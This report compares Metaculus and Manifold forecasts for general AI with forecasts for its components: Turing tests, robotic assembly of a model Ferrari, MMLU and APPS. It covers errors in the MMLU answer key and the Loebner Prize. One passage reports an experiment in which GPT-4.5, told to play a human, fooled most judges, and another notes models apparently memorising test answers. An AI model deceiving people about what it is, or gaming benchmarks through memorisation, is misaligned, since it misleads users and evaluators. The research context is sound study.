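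To win the bet for Kurzweil, the computer has to convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank has to be at least as good as that of two of the three humans. This pass mark is stricter than the one in 11861, which only requires half the judges to rank the AI above a fifth of the humans. But the summary of the bet that Manifold reproduces doesn't require expert judges or expert human participants.

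The October forecast for the long Turing test implies about a 54% chance that an AI passes it before 2030. The median was 10 May 2029 and the upper quartile was October 2033. The end of 2029 is about 15% of the way between them, so straight-line interpolation adds nearly four points to 50% (own arithmetic). The true curve is probably steeper than a straight line just after the median, but even at the average slope between the lower quartile and the median, the chance would be only about 56%.

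The 85% and 54% forecasts are compatible despite the 31-point difference, because an AI could win the bet with ordinary judges and never face expert ones. The difference is still awkward, because it implies that in more than a third of the futures where an AI wins the bet before 2030, nobody would yet have published an expert test that an AI had passed, even with the more lenient pass mark (own arithmetic).

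Part of the explanation may be that someone has committed to holding the bet's test. In the comments under Manifold's market, one user doubted that anyone was planning a test of this quality, and another replied that the bet's organisers, at least, seemed committed to holding theirs in 2029. An AI might be able to pass an expert test by then even if nobody has recruited the experts for one.

That probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Manifold's market is about when an AI capable of passing a high-quality test will exist, whether or not anyone runs one. According to a comment there, the probabilities for the years 2025 to 2029 added up to 62% at one point. This is weak evidence, because the comment has no visible date and Manifold's traders are a different group, but 62% is much closer to the long Turing test forecast than to the 85% for the bet.

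The bet could also end without a test. Several commenters thought Kapor might concede if he came to believe that AI could pass, or Kurzweil might concede if no developer was willing to train a system to deceive people so thoroughly. Anyone who expects Kapor to concede, and Metaculus to count the concession, has a reason to give the bet question a higher probability than the technology alone would justify.

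The choice between these two questions can change the result of the check on general AI. In the October forecast, general AI had about a 32% chance before 2030 (own arithmetic). This is below both the 54% for the long Turing test and the 85% for the bet, so it passes against either question. But a forecast of 70% for general AI would pass against the bet and fail against the long Turing test. In February 2025, general AI had about a 48% chance before 2030 and the long Turing test about 56% (own arithmetic). A comparison with the bet alone would not have shown that these two forecasts were only eight points apart.

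Neither question gives a true upper limit for general AI. The bet accepts ordinary judges, as 5121 does, but it depends on one organisation holding one test on time. The long Turing test (11861) needs experts, but it is the better comparison because it isn't tied to a single event or place, and it has the same author and the same kind of date forecast as 5121.

### What the experiments have found

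In March 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego published the best-known recent experiment in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge held two simultaneous text conversations, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a human persona, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

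GPT-4.5's score would exceed the pass mark in Metaculus question 11861. Each judge compared the model with one human, and far more than half rated the model as more human. But the experiment lasted five minutes instead of the required two hours, and the judges were students and people recruited online, not experts.

The results reflect the judges' lack of expertise. Almost a quarter of those who faced ELIZA chose a sixty-year-old program over a real person, which an AI researcher would be unlikely to do. Those who faced GPT-4.5 were wrong 73% of the time. As a commenter on Manifold pointed out, a judge who can't tell the difference should do no worse than a coin toss. These judges were noticing real differences but misinterpreting them, perhaps because they expected a machine to sound stiff and formal. Experts who knew how the persona instructions change a model's style could correct that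 mistake, and GPT-4.5's advantage over the human participants might disappear or reverse.

The commenters disagreed about how much the result meant for longer tests. One called it strong evidence that an AI could already pass the full version or would very soon. Another thought the result was useful but came from the opposite end of the range from a high-quality test, which would have AI experts as judges, scientists with doctorates as human participants, and hours for each interview. The experiment can't settle this because it has no data beyond five minutes. A longer conversation gives a judge more chances to find a contradiction, but it may also give a persuasive model more time to convince the judge.

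Jones and Bergen's result does weaken one argument from the same discussion, that no AI will pass because no developer will train a system to lie well enough. They gave GPT-4.5 written instructions, without training it to deceive anyone, and it kept up the pretence for five minutes. A short test evidently doesn't require special training in deception, though newer models might refuse such instructions or drop the persona at some point in two hours of hostile questions.

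The experiment did not resolve any of the three Metaculus questions. The test was too short for 5121, which also requires the same system to meet the other three parts. It was also too short for 11861 and had the wrong judges, and only the Long Now Foundation's own test counts for the bet. The long Turing test question was still open in late October 2025, so no longer or expert-judged test had satisfied it by then. A list beside Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), in a copy stored on 17 November, has the same forecast of 10 May 2029. The median for the long Turing test moved five months later between February and October, a period that included the experiment's publication.

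## Robotic assembly of a model car

The model car is the only part of the general AI question (5121) that needs a body, and Ånestrand thought it was probably the part holding general AI back. Metaculus appears to have no standalone question about this kit or any similar one, so nobody can apply the ordering rule to it directly. The alternatives are to compare the general AI forecast with forecasts about other robots, or to work out what the general AI forecast implies about the car.

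### What the kit demands

The 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 is a large kit for adults and older teenagers, with plastic, metal and rubber parts. The instructions come in a series of booklets. The first, Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), covers six stages, and the last, Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*, ends at stage 112. These two booklets contain 128 numbered steps in 16 stages, an average of eight per stage, which suggests about 900 steps for the whole car (own arithmetic).

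The first stage is awkward for a robot. The builder cuts out three decals, soaks them in warm water for about 30 seconds, slides them off their backing with tweezers and lines them up with small marks on the front spoiler. After they dry for several hours, the builder sands the chrome off the edges of the spoiler, because plastic glue doesn't stick to chrome, and glues on two brackets without damaging the decals. Later stages rely more on screws and press fits. The builder tightens one wheel screw fully, then loosens it half a turn so the wheel can rotate.

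Much of the information is in photographs, where circles and arrows mark the holes and pins, so a system that read only the text would get stuck. Any system would also have to recognize when to ignore an apparent fault. For example, the brake disc is loose at one point, and Centauria tells the builder not to worry because the parts that hold it come later.

Other steps depend on how well the pieces fit. If an upright on the rear wing won't go all the way into its slot, Agora Models suggests widening the slot with the tip of a knife. Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02* warns that the holes in some engine parts may need small adjustments. In *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4*, posted on a Ferrari enthusiasts' forum, spirot (2021) reported that the rubber tyres were very hard and that the suspension screws needed a lot of force and some heat but still left some play.

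A robot that completed each step 99% of the time and couldn't repair its mistakes would finish all 900 steps about once in 8,500 attempts. At 99.9% per step, it would finish 41% of the time. Both figures are this report's own calculations and treat errors as independent. Repairs would help a great deal, since a robot can pick up a dropped screw, but some mistakes, such as glue on a decal, are hard to undo.

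### How much "equivalent" could cover

For question 5121, Metaculus accepts "the equivalent of" the kit or a "sufficiently similar demonstration". A committee would presumably accept another large car kit with glue and small screws, and reject a toy with 50 pieces. A big LEGO car, a wardrobe or a desktop computer would be harder to judge. A strict reading could easily make the forecast several years later than a loose one.

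Even a strict reading of the task could leave out some of the work. The car already has a standard rear wing before stage 103, and the last ten stages add a different wing, rain tyres and display stands. Painting the seat to look worn is also optional.

The criteria set no limit on time or failed attempts, don't forbid special clamps or extra arms, and don't define "satisfactorily". They also don't specify whether the system may practise on the same kit beforehand. The phrases "general robotic capabilities" and "human-readable instructions" suggest that it should work from the booklets, but a developer could train a robot on every step and then film one good run. The weakly general AI question (3479) limits the number of SAT exams in the training data, which closes a similar loophole for its mathematics part.

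### What robots could assemble in 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed what autonomous robots could do on practical tasks and put furniture assembly in its lowest category, "early research stage". To pass, a robot had to build an IKEA piece comparable to a dressing table within four times the average human time, without having trained on that piece. In the closest demonstration, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, held planks in place while a person put in all the screws. The robot could work with only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

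No robot had attempted the review's computer-assembly task, which involves connecting several cables inside a cramped case. Robots had done better on short, separate skills:

| Skill | Success rate | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting four types of rigid connector | 100% | 27 seconds each |
| Plugging flexible cables into battery packs (the company CATL's claim) | 99% | Human speed |
| Threading shoelaces through eyelets | 83% | About 5 times slower than a person |
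| Physical Intelligence's household challenges, including using a key | About 52% on average | About 5 times slower with the key |
| Picking and moving goods in warehouses (roboticists' estimates) | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | Close to human or faster |

Of the skills in the table, only warehouse picking and inserting rigid connectors may reach the 99.9% needed for a realistic 900-step build without repairs. Picking is much simpler than assembly, and rigid connectors are easier to handle than flexible cables. Epoch AI found that most demonstrations used robots trained on one task in one setting, with no evidence that the skill carried over to new objects. That is a serious weakness in a general robot, but it would matter less for the model car if the committee allowed practice on the same kit.

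In the usual training method, according to an article in IEEE Spectrum, people operate the robot by remote control and record an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate them. The operators generally can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists, so the network learns little about how hard to push. This prepares it poorly for stiff tyres and for screws that the builder must tighten "but not excessively". The amount of recording would be large but not prohibitive, since 300 recordings of 20 seconds for each of 900 steps would total 1,500 hours (own arithmetic).

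The roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges that he expected to remain unsolved for years, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Its average success rate was about 52%, but each challenge required just one success, as does the model-car requirement. However, each challenge was far shorter than assembling a 112-stage kit.

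In *The Robots Build Now, Too*, the robotics company Generalist says that its robot can look at a small LEGO structure a person has made and copy it, with no engineering specific to the task. This is the company's own account, and copying a visible object is easier than following an instruction booklet. Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* describes a simulated block-building test in which agents based on models such as GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash failed the hard tasks. Developers have since released stronger models, so this result may be out of date.

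### Forecasts for other robots

Three Metaculus questions are fairly close to the model-car requirement. The first two forecasts below appear in a list beside Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), which is about changing nappies. The third is from Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*.

| Standalone question | Forecast from | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Forecasters | Relation to the model car |
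|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEGO construction at a kindergartner's level | October 2025 | 28 Apr 2025 | 30 Mar 2027 | 7 Jan 2030 | 219 | The car probably implies it |
| Reliable and general household robot | October 2025 | 24 Apr 2029 | Aug 2032 | Jun 2038 | 53 | Neither implies the other |
| Commercially available robots that build a PC | June 2026 | – | 13 Aug 2030 | – | 19 | Neither implies the other |

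A robot that could build the Ferrari from its booklets could almost certainly match a five-year-old with LEGO. The exception is if "parity" includes speed or inventing a design, since building one car would demonstrate neither. Matching a five-year-old with LEGO certainly doesn't imply being able to build the car. In the same month, the median forecast for general AI was June 2033, six years later than the LEGO median. That order is consistent, but it is weak evidence that the forecasts agree, because the LEGO task is so much easier.

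The LEGO forecast was also out of date. In October 2025, its lower quartile was already six months in the past, but the question was still open. The same was true in December 2024, when a copy of Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?* showed a lower quartile of 15 June 2024 and a median of 18 September 2026, with 214 forecasters. The October 2025 forecast put about 31% of its probability on dates that had already passed. Removing that share and rescaling the rest moves the median to around the end of 2028 (own arithmetic).

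A robot could do household chores without being able to assemble the model car, or the reverse. A Manifold question with nearly the same title as the household robot question, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, gives an idea of what such a robot might have to do. It must master at least five of six groups of chores in real homes, take no more than five times as long as a person, and fail no more than 5% of the time. None of the chores is assembly, so a robot could meet this standard with hands too clumsy to apply decals. A laboratory robot could also build one model Ferrari on a bench without being able to do chores in a kitchen.

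In October 2025, forecasters gave general AI a 25% chance of arriving by 13 October 2028, six months before the household robot reached 25%. This would break the ordering rule if general AI required a household robot, but it requires only one successful assembly of a model car, so the forecasts are compatible. They suggest that forecasters either expected a bench demonstration well before a dependable home robot or hadn't thought much about the robotics.

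The word "commercially" makes the PC question's standard stricter than a laboratory demonstration, but a PC has fewer and more standardised parts than the Ferrari and needs no glue or paint. In June 2026, general AI had about a 34% chance of arriving by the PC question's median date (own arithmetic), so PC assembly was forecast to come first. The later general AI forecast has a median of 8 November 2030, only three months after the PC date, but the PC forecast may also have moved since June.

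Manifold's play-money market *When will a humanoid robot be able to unbox a 5,000+ piece* has the task most like assembling the model car. The robot must build a previously unreleased LEGO set from its manual without help, so it can't have practised on that set. The market displays June 2034, which is a mean made later by a small chance of very distant dates. The median is in 2029 (own arithmetic). The market has only four traders, so it deserves almost no weight.

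### What the general AI forecast leaves for the other parts

The chance of general AI by a given date, divided by the chance that a system has passed the Turing test by then, is the chance that the other requirements are met if the Turing test has been passed. Those requirements are assembling the car, passing the exam and coding benchmarks, and having a single system do everything. In February 2025, the Metaculus median for general AI was April 2030, and the result for that date was 88% (50% divided by 57%). In October, the median was June 2033, and the result was 68% (50% divided by 73%).

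The calculation treats the long Turing test as equivalent to the Turing part of question 5121, although the long test is probably harder. If the Turing part had an 85% chance of being passed by June 2033, the implied chance for the other parts would be only 59% (own arithmetic).

The two results also refer to dates more than three years apart. When both are calculated for April 2030, the figure falls from 88% to 60% (own arithmetic). This fall would be expected if forecasters had come to see robotics as the main obstacle while the chatbot parts came closer. It could also occur if forecasters had grown more doubtful about combining the parts in one system, or had neglected the small Turing test question.

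The fall might not be real. The copy of the long Turing test forecast that Metaculus served in February 2025 has a banner for a user survey. The same banner appears on a copy of Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* from 8 October 2024, so the Turing test forecast may be several months older than it seems. A list beside Anthony's question, saved on the same February day, also gives 31 July 2032 for general AI instead of April 2030. Ånestrand's quartiles from early February are close to those in the April 2030 copy, so that copy is probably current and the list may be left over from autumn 2024. If the Turing test forecast is equally old, it should be paired with the 2032 date, and the first result should be 72% instead of 88%.

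An intermediate forecast doesn't settle whether the percentage clearly declined. On 9 August 2025, Metaculus forecast general AI for July 2032. Combined with the October forecast for the long Turing test, that gives 74% (own arithmetic). The series is then either 88%, 74% and 68%, which is a clear decline, or 72%, 74% and 68%, which is almost flat.

The two October forecasts alone still limit what forecasters could consistently believe about the car. They gave general AI a 50% chance by June 2033, so they had to give the car at least 50%, because general AI requires it. If the car and the Turing test were the only obstacles, the car's chance was at most 77%, which is the 50% chance that general AI exists plus the 27% chance that no system has passed the Turing test. If the two were also independent, the car's chance was 68% (own arithmetic). Even 50% was fairly optimistic for a build of about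 900 steps, since Epoch AI found that robots had shown only fragments of what it takes to assemble unfamiliar flat-pack furniture. But forecasters were allowing nearly eight years, and a committee might accept something simpler than the Ferrari.

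## The exam and coding benchmarks

The other two parts of the general AI question (5121) are benchmarks that a computer can score without a judge. The criteria don't link to a separate question on either, but Metaculus has a similar question for each. In question 5276, forecasters predict when AI will achieve "competency" on the MMLU exam, and in question 7398, they predict when an AI will solve over 80% of competition-level coding problems on its first try. They expected both long before general AI. The bigger difficulty is that a system could have the required abilities without ever formally meeting the requirements, because some of the exam's official answers are wrong and few developers still publish scores on this coding benchmark.

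### How the scoring works

MMLU questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which introduced the exam, reports that ordinary people recruited online scored 34.5%. It estimates expert accuracy at about 89.8%, using the 95th percentile of real exam-takers where that was known and an educated guess elsewhere. The 90% average in question 5121 is therefore roughly what 57 strong specialists would average if each answered only the questions in their own subject.

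The older wording of 5121 uses the mean "across all tasks", which gives each subject the same weight. Averaging over all 14,042 questions instead would give professional law, which has 1,534 of them, about six times as much weight. A model that scored 75% in law and 91% in every other subject would average 90.7% by subject and 89.3% by question (own arithmetic), so it would pass only if the average were taken by subject.

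APPS tests programming. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, collected 10,000 problems from websites where programmers practise and compete, and kept half of them for testing. The test half has three levels:

- 1,000 introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a piece of text
- 3,000 interview-level problems, which may require data structures such as trees or graphs
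- 1,000 competition-level problems, comparable to those in the most advanced school and university contests.

The model reads a problem description, on average about 300 words long, and writes a Python program that must pass all of the problem's test cases, of which there are about 21. Allowing only one answer per problem lowers scores. GPT-Neo, an early open model, solved 3.9% of the introductory problems with one program each and 5.5% with the best of five. No model in the 2021 paper solved more than 0.7% of the interview-level problems on its first attempt, while question 5121 requires 90%.

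### How closely the thresholds match

The title of Metaculus question 5276, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions across diverse fields* (2020), doesn't specify a score for "competency". Google announced in December 2023 that its Gemini Ultra model had averaged 90.0% on MMLU, using a method that sampled 32 answers per question, but the Metaculus question was still open almost two years later. It probably requires more than a 90% average, and a minimum score in each subject would explain the delay.

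If that minimum is 75%, question 5276 matches the older wording of 5121 and is stricter than the current wording, which requires only the average. If "competency" means only a 90% average, 5276 matches the current wording, but it is hard to see why Metaculus would have left 5276 open, unless the administrators rejected Google's method or overlooked later scores.

The coding thresholds are easier to compare. Question 7398 very likely requires over 80% top-1 strict accuracy on the competition-level problems in APPS, the condition that *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (Barnett and Besiroglu, April 2022) spells out. Question 5121 requires a higher score on the easier interview-level problems. A system that solved 92% of interview-level problems and 60% of competition-level problems would therefore meet the coding part of 5121 but not 7398, while one that solved 85% of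 each would meet only 7398.

Scores usually fall as problems get harder, so a system that scores over 80% at competition level would probably score near or above 90% at interview level, although faulty tests could lower the interview score. Question 7398 is a proxy that is probably harder than the required part.

### The forecasts in 2025

| Period and question | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Forecasters |
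|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025, MMLU | – | 4 Aug 2025 | – | – |
| February 2025, competition coding | 25 Jun 2025 | 18 Mar 2027 | 3 Feb 2030 | 138 |
| February 2025, general AI | 10 Oct 2026 | 4 Apr 2030 | 18 Apr 2038 | 1,499 |
| November 2025, MMLU | 31 Dec 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 26 May 2027 | 91 |
| October 2025, competition coding | 27 Sep 2025 | 26 May 2027 | 21 Feb 2030 | 141 |
| Late October 2025, general AI | 13 Oct 2028 | Jun 2033 | Jun 2045 | about 1,800 |

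The February forecasts for both benchmarks come from a copy of Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level*, which shows the MMLU median in a list of related questions. The October coding forecast comes from a similar list in *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024). The last MMLU forecast is a few weeks newer than the general AI forecast, but the margins are too large for this to matter.

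The forecasts pass every available comparison, but these benchmarks only loosely limit the general AI forecast. In February, the general AI median could have been three years earlier without breaking the rule for competition coding, and four years and eight months earlier without breaking it for MMLU. For the long Turing test, it could have been only 16 months earlier. Forecasters gave general AI a 50% chance by April 2030, and competition coding more than a 75% chance by the same date. The more likely a part is by a given date, the less it limits the general AI forecast for that date. These benchmark medians are consistent with expecting general AI in either late 2027 or 2060.

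### Forecasts that fell behind the calendar

On 11 November 2025, the lower quartile of the MMLU forecast was more than ten months in the past, and the median was eight weeks away. About 46% of the probability was on dates that had already passed without the question resolving. Removing that share and rescaling the rest moves the median from January 2026 to about April 2027 (own arithmetic). The corrected median is still six years before the general AI median at the time, so the correction doesn't affect the check.

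The lower quartile of the coding forecast moved later as time passed. It was 25 June 2025 in the February copy, 21 July in a copy from 19 July, only two days ahead, and 27 September by October. Only three more people had joined the question since February. A small group of forecasters who update occasionally would produce this pattern, whatever was happening in AI.

Earlier forecasts for the exam were too low. According to Metaculus' *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025*, a set of questions on the best reported ("state-of-the-art") score, the result for June 2022 was 67.5%, well outside the ranges that paid forecasters on another site, Hypermind, had given. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* also concludes that most people significantly underestimated progress on MMLU and on a mathematics benchmark. A later forecast was more accurate. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive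 Multitask dataset* shows a median forecast of 86.6% and a result of 86.4%, presumably for June 2023.

So by 2023 forecasters could predict the average score well, but they were still giving dates for question 5276 that passed without a resolution. Another change in that forecast suggests why. In a copy from 4 July 2025, Metaculus shows a 0.9% chance that the MMLU question resolves after December 2039, and by November the chance had risen to 6.3%. The exam didn't get harder in those four months, but some forecasters may have begun to doubt that anyone would publish the necessary scores, or that the scores were achievable. Only five people had joined, but if theirs were the newest forecasts, they would carry about a quarter of the total weight (own arithmetic), so the change could reflect very few people's opinions.

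### Wrong answers in the MMLU key

There is good reason to doubt that a 75% minimum in every subject is achievable. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects, looking up the original source where they could find it. The researchers estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions have some fault, such as missing context, two correct options, or a wrong official answer.

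The experts found no faults in nine subjects, including philosophy and prehistory, but in virology 57 of the 100 questions they checked were faulty, and 33 of those had the wrong official answer. A virologist who chose the true answer every time would be marked wrong on those 33 and could score at most 67% in the sample. There are 166 virology questions in total, so the share with wrong official answers in the full set is probably between 27% and 39%, which puts the maximum score between 61% and 73%, still below 75% (own arithmetic).

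The scores of the leading models from mid-2024 fit this explanation. On virology, ten of them scored between 55% and 60%, but between 86% and 93% when Gema and colleagues counted only the questions without errors. The models knew enough virology to pass comfortably, but failed when graded with the official answer key.

Of the 100 college chemistry questions, 21 have the wrong official answer, so a perfect chemist could expect at most 79% and would have almost no room for mistakes if the threshold were 75%. The models scored between 53% and 65% on all the questions, and between 64% and 76% on the sound ones alone. Most of them would have missed a 75% threshold even with a corrected key. So in mid-2024 the old exam requirement was unmet partly because of the exam's errors and partly because the models weren't good enough.

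Later models are presumably better at chemistry, but more knowledge can't get a model to the 75% minimum in virology, because the answer key has too many errors. Even an expert who answered honestly would fall short. A model could pass only by giving some of the key's wrong answers, which it could do if it had memorised them. Gema and colleagues found signs that this can happen. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, perhaps because they had memorised the exam from their training data.

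Barnett and Besiroglu's bet had the same problem, though they didn't know it. One of its seven events was a score above 80% in every MMLU subject, and they excluded any model that had trained on the test questions. Both men conceded in 2023, Barnett in March and Besiroglu in December. In a retrospective under the post, one of them wrote that 80% would not even show high competency in a subject, because guessing alone gives 25%. That is a fair point about ability, but with this answer key it is practically impossible for a model that hasn't trained on the questions to score 80% in virology.

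The faulty questions affect the average much less. A model that was marked wrong on all of them would need about 96% on the others to average 90%. A model that was marked wrong only on those with a wrong official answer or no correct option would need about 92% (own arithmetic). When Metaculus dropped the 75% minimum from question 5121, it therefore removed the condition that the faulty answer key had made almost impossible to meet and kept the 90% average, which models could reach.

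### Missing scores and faulty tests in APPS

The public record for APPS is limited. A Metaculus question opened in August 2022 asked for the best first-attempt score on the easiest level in each year from 2022 to 2025. Forecasters were too optimistic about one year, when the median forecast was 11.9% and the result was 7.08%. They were too pessimistic about another, presumably later, year, when the forecast was 42.5% and the result was 54.5%. The final resolution was due on 31 December 2025 but was still pending in June 2026.

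None of these results concerns the interview-level problems that 5121 specifies. In February 2025, the only APPS score Ånestrand could find was GPT-4's 22%. He guessed that OpenAI's o3 would get above 50%, based on another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, on which o3 had scored 71.7% and GPT-4 22.4%. He named APPS and robotics as the two requirements that AI seemed furthest from meeting. His guess was reasonable, but 50% is far below the required 90%, and an old score for GPT-4 can't show how newer models would do.

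Researchers still use the APPS problems, though not always to rank models. *Proving the Coding Interview* (2025) uses them to build a harder benchmark, in which a model must write code and prove mathematically that the code works. The paper treats ordinary coding ability as something other benchmarks already measure well. A lab with a strong new model has little to gain from publishing an APPS score, since readers would expect a high one.

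Testing a model on APPS costs little, so a developer who wanted to claim general AI could easily fill this gap. Faults in the tests would be harder to work around. Hendrycks and colleagues checked for one such fault, tests that accept wrong programs. GPT-Neo had passed 12 of the problems with only two test cases, but 8 of those 12 programs were wrong. Such problems are a small part of the benchmark, and this fault makes scores too high.

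The researchers didn't check for the opposite error, correct programs that fail the tests. They assumed there were none, because the test cases came from websites with many users who would have noticed. But the researchers also converted the problem texts and put the test cases into a common format, which could have introduced mistakes. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on a program-writing system from DeepMind, mentions test problems in Russian, which a model can probably read, and one with no description, which a model can't solve.

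*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's Codex model, reports that Codex often found a correct solution that ran too slowly to pass. It is fair to expect a programmer to write efficient code, but whether a program meets a time limit also depends on the tester's computer, so two laboratories could get different scores for the same programs.

No one seems to have measured an error rate for the interview-level problems, as was done for MMLU. A score of 90% allows 300 failures out of 3,000. If the tests for 5% of the problems reject every correct program, a system must solve about 95% of the rest. If the tests for 8% do, it must solve about 98%. Above 10%, no system can reach the threshold by writing correct programs (own arithmetic). The 80% threshold in question 7398 stays reachable unless more than 20% of the competition-level problems are faulty, so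 the nominally harder question could resolve while the coding part of 5121 remained out of reach.

### When an unmet part delays the whole

A faulty benchmark delays the official date for general AI only if the people who resolve question 5121 apply the threshold literally. Suppose a laboratory has a system that passes the Turing test, builds the car, averages 94% on MMLU and scores 88% on interview-level APPS problems, and an audit shows that most of the APPS failures come from bad tests. Its developers couldn't truthfully say it meets the 90% APPS requirement. The special committee might vote that it does, or it might insist on the number, in which case the official date would depend on when somebody corrected the dataset.

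The same problem can affect the standalone question on a part without affecting the question on the whole. If question 5276 still has a 75% minimum for every subject, the virology answer key could keep it open for years after 5121 has resolved on the easier average. A question can also end with no date. Lawrence (2023) asked about an MMLU score in *When will a Chinese entity develop a model surpassing GPT-4's few-shot performance*. The median forecast was May 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question in September 2025, closing it without a result.

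Forecasters who take the wording seriously should therefore allow for a delay before AI has the ability and another before the official score reflects it. The 6.3% chance of the MMLU question resolving after December 2039 looks like an allowance for the second delay. If general AI required the same result, it could have at most a 93.7% chance by that date. The October 2025 forecast gave general AI less than a 75% chance, so the two forecasts are still consistent.

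## The weakly general AI question and the Loebner Silver Prize test

MMLU and APPS have faults, but anyone can still download them and test a system. The weakly general AI question (3479) requires a system to reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver ...", but the prize ended after 2019. The nearest standalone question with a current date forecast is the long Turing test question (11861). In October 2025, the two medians were in the wrong order, with weakly general AI a year and a half earlier than the long Turing test.

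### The contest and its silver medal

The Loebner Prize was an annual competition in which judges exchanged text messages with programs and people. The best program each year won a bronze medal, regardless of how convincing it was. Alan Turing had imagined machines that would fool an average judge at least 30% of the time after five minutes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the contest's entrants had come nowhere near success by the end of the twentieth century. After the first contest, Shieber (1993) argued in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* that the competition had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful result.

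To win the silver medal, a program had to fool half the judges. The LessWrong post *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) describes the format used up to 2018. The final had four judges, four programs and four people. In each of four rounds, each judge questioned one program and one person for 25 minutes. Each program therefore faced 100 minutes of questioning, 25 from each judge.

With only four judges, luck matters a lot. The table shows my calculation of the chance of fooling at least two of them if each judge decides independently.

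| Chance that a judge mistakes the program for the person | Chance of meeting the silver standard |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% |
| 30% | 35% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 68% | 90% |
| 73% | 94% |

A perfect imitation of a person would leave each judge guessing, so it would fail almost a third of the time. The LessWrong author noticed this problem but didn't know how the organisers dealt with it. The problem is worse in question 3479, which requires a program to pass "reliably". If that means nine contests out of ten, the program would have to seem more human than the actual person to 68% of judges. A committee would probably settle for less. Judges in Jones and Bergen's experiment picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but expert judges with 25 minutes each would be harder to fool.

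The 2019 contest had no judges, and the organisers never held another. Question 3479 remained usable because it requires a test of the same type, not the medal itself, and because a credible statement from a system's developers is acceptable. But no neutral organisation now runs the test, and people can disagree about which year's rules define the "type". *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) explains that people already disagree about whether language models have passed the Turing test. If a developer claimed to have met the silver standard, Aguirre and his two experts might have to settle a similar dispute.

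Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), question 8025, asked about the medal itself. It opened on 24 September 2021, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous on 27 October, presumably because the contest had ended. Its five forecasters had a median of July 2031, with quartiles of 24 May 2026 and June 2037. Their combined forecast gave a 10.4% chance of an award before 20 October 2021, less than four weeks after the question opened, although there was no contest in which to win the medal.

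The ordering rule doesn't apply to that forecast, because weakly general AI can arrive without anyone winning a medal. So the forecasts would have been consistent even if the weakly general AI median had been earlier than July 2031 in those five weeks.

### The argument that this is the hardest part

In May 2023, the LessWrong author thought the silver test was the hardest of the four parts because it is the only adversarial one. The Winograd questions, SAT questions and game stay the same whatever a system is bad at, but a judge who finds a weakness can spend the rest of the conversation on it.

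The contest's preliminary round had no such follow-up. Each program answered 20 questions chosen in advance, and the author thought a suitably trained GPT-4 could probably have answered them as well as a person. The final was far harder. The chatbot Mitsuku, which won the bronze medal in 2018, fell far short of the silver standard. In the author's experience, even a judge without practice could usually identify a 2023 bot within two minutes.

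A program can also fail the test by knowing too much. Mitsuku's creator, Steve Worswick, pointed out that someone who immediately gave the exact population of Norway wouldn't seem very human. The LessWrong author expected further training, or perhaps just better instructions, to fix this. Jones and Bergen's experiment supports that guess, because GPT-4.5 got its high score with written instructions to play a human character. Their result also means that the two-minute observation no longer holds for ordinary judges.

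At the time of the post, Metaculus forecasters gave weakly general AI a 25% chance of arriving by July 2024, and the author found it hard to imagine how that could happen. One commenter replied that it would be more useful to imagine AI taking over all AI software research by then, since systems able to do that would soon be able to pass the silver test too. The author agreed that this might happen eventually but thought it even less likely by July 2024. The author estimated that OpenAI couldn't release GPT-5 before September 2024, so some other system would have had to do it.

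The author was right about July 2024, though an event given a 25% chance should fail to happen three times out of four. On 21 December 2024, the lower quartile on Anthony's question was 10 September 2025, and by the end of August 2025 it was 9 January 2026. Both dates also passed with the question still open. If all three forecasts were sound, three such misses in a row had about a 42% chance (own arithmetic), so the record is only weak evidence of overoptimism.

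The median also moved later. A play-money market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, lists the Metaculus median on the day the market opened as 18 October 2025. On that date, the median was again about two years away.

### Weakly general AI before the long Turing test

The forecasts below cover about two years.

| Forecast from | Question | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
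| 21 December 2024 | Weakly general AI | 10 Sep 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 5 Oct 2029 | 1,554 |
| Autumn 2024 to February 2025 | Long Turing test | 23 May 2026 | 4 Dec 2028 | 19 Aug 2033 | 171 |
| 31 August 2025 | Weakly general AI | 9 Jan 2026 | 19 Apr 2027 | 5 Jun 2030 | 1,674 |
| 30 October 2025 | Weakly general AI | – | 17 Oct 2027 | – | about 1,700 |
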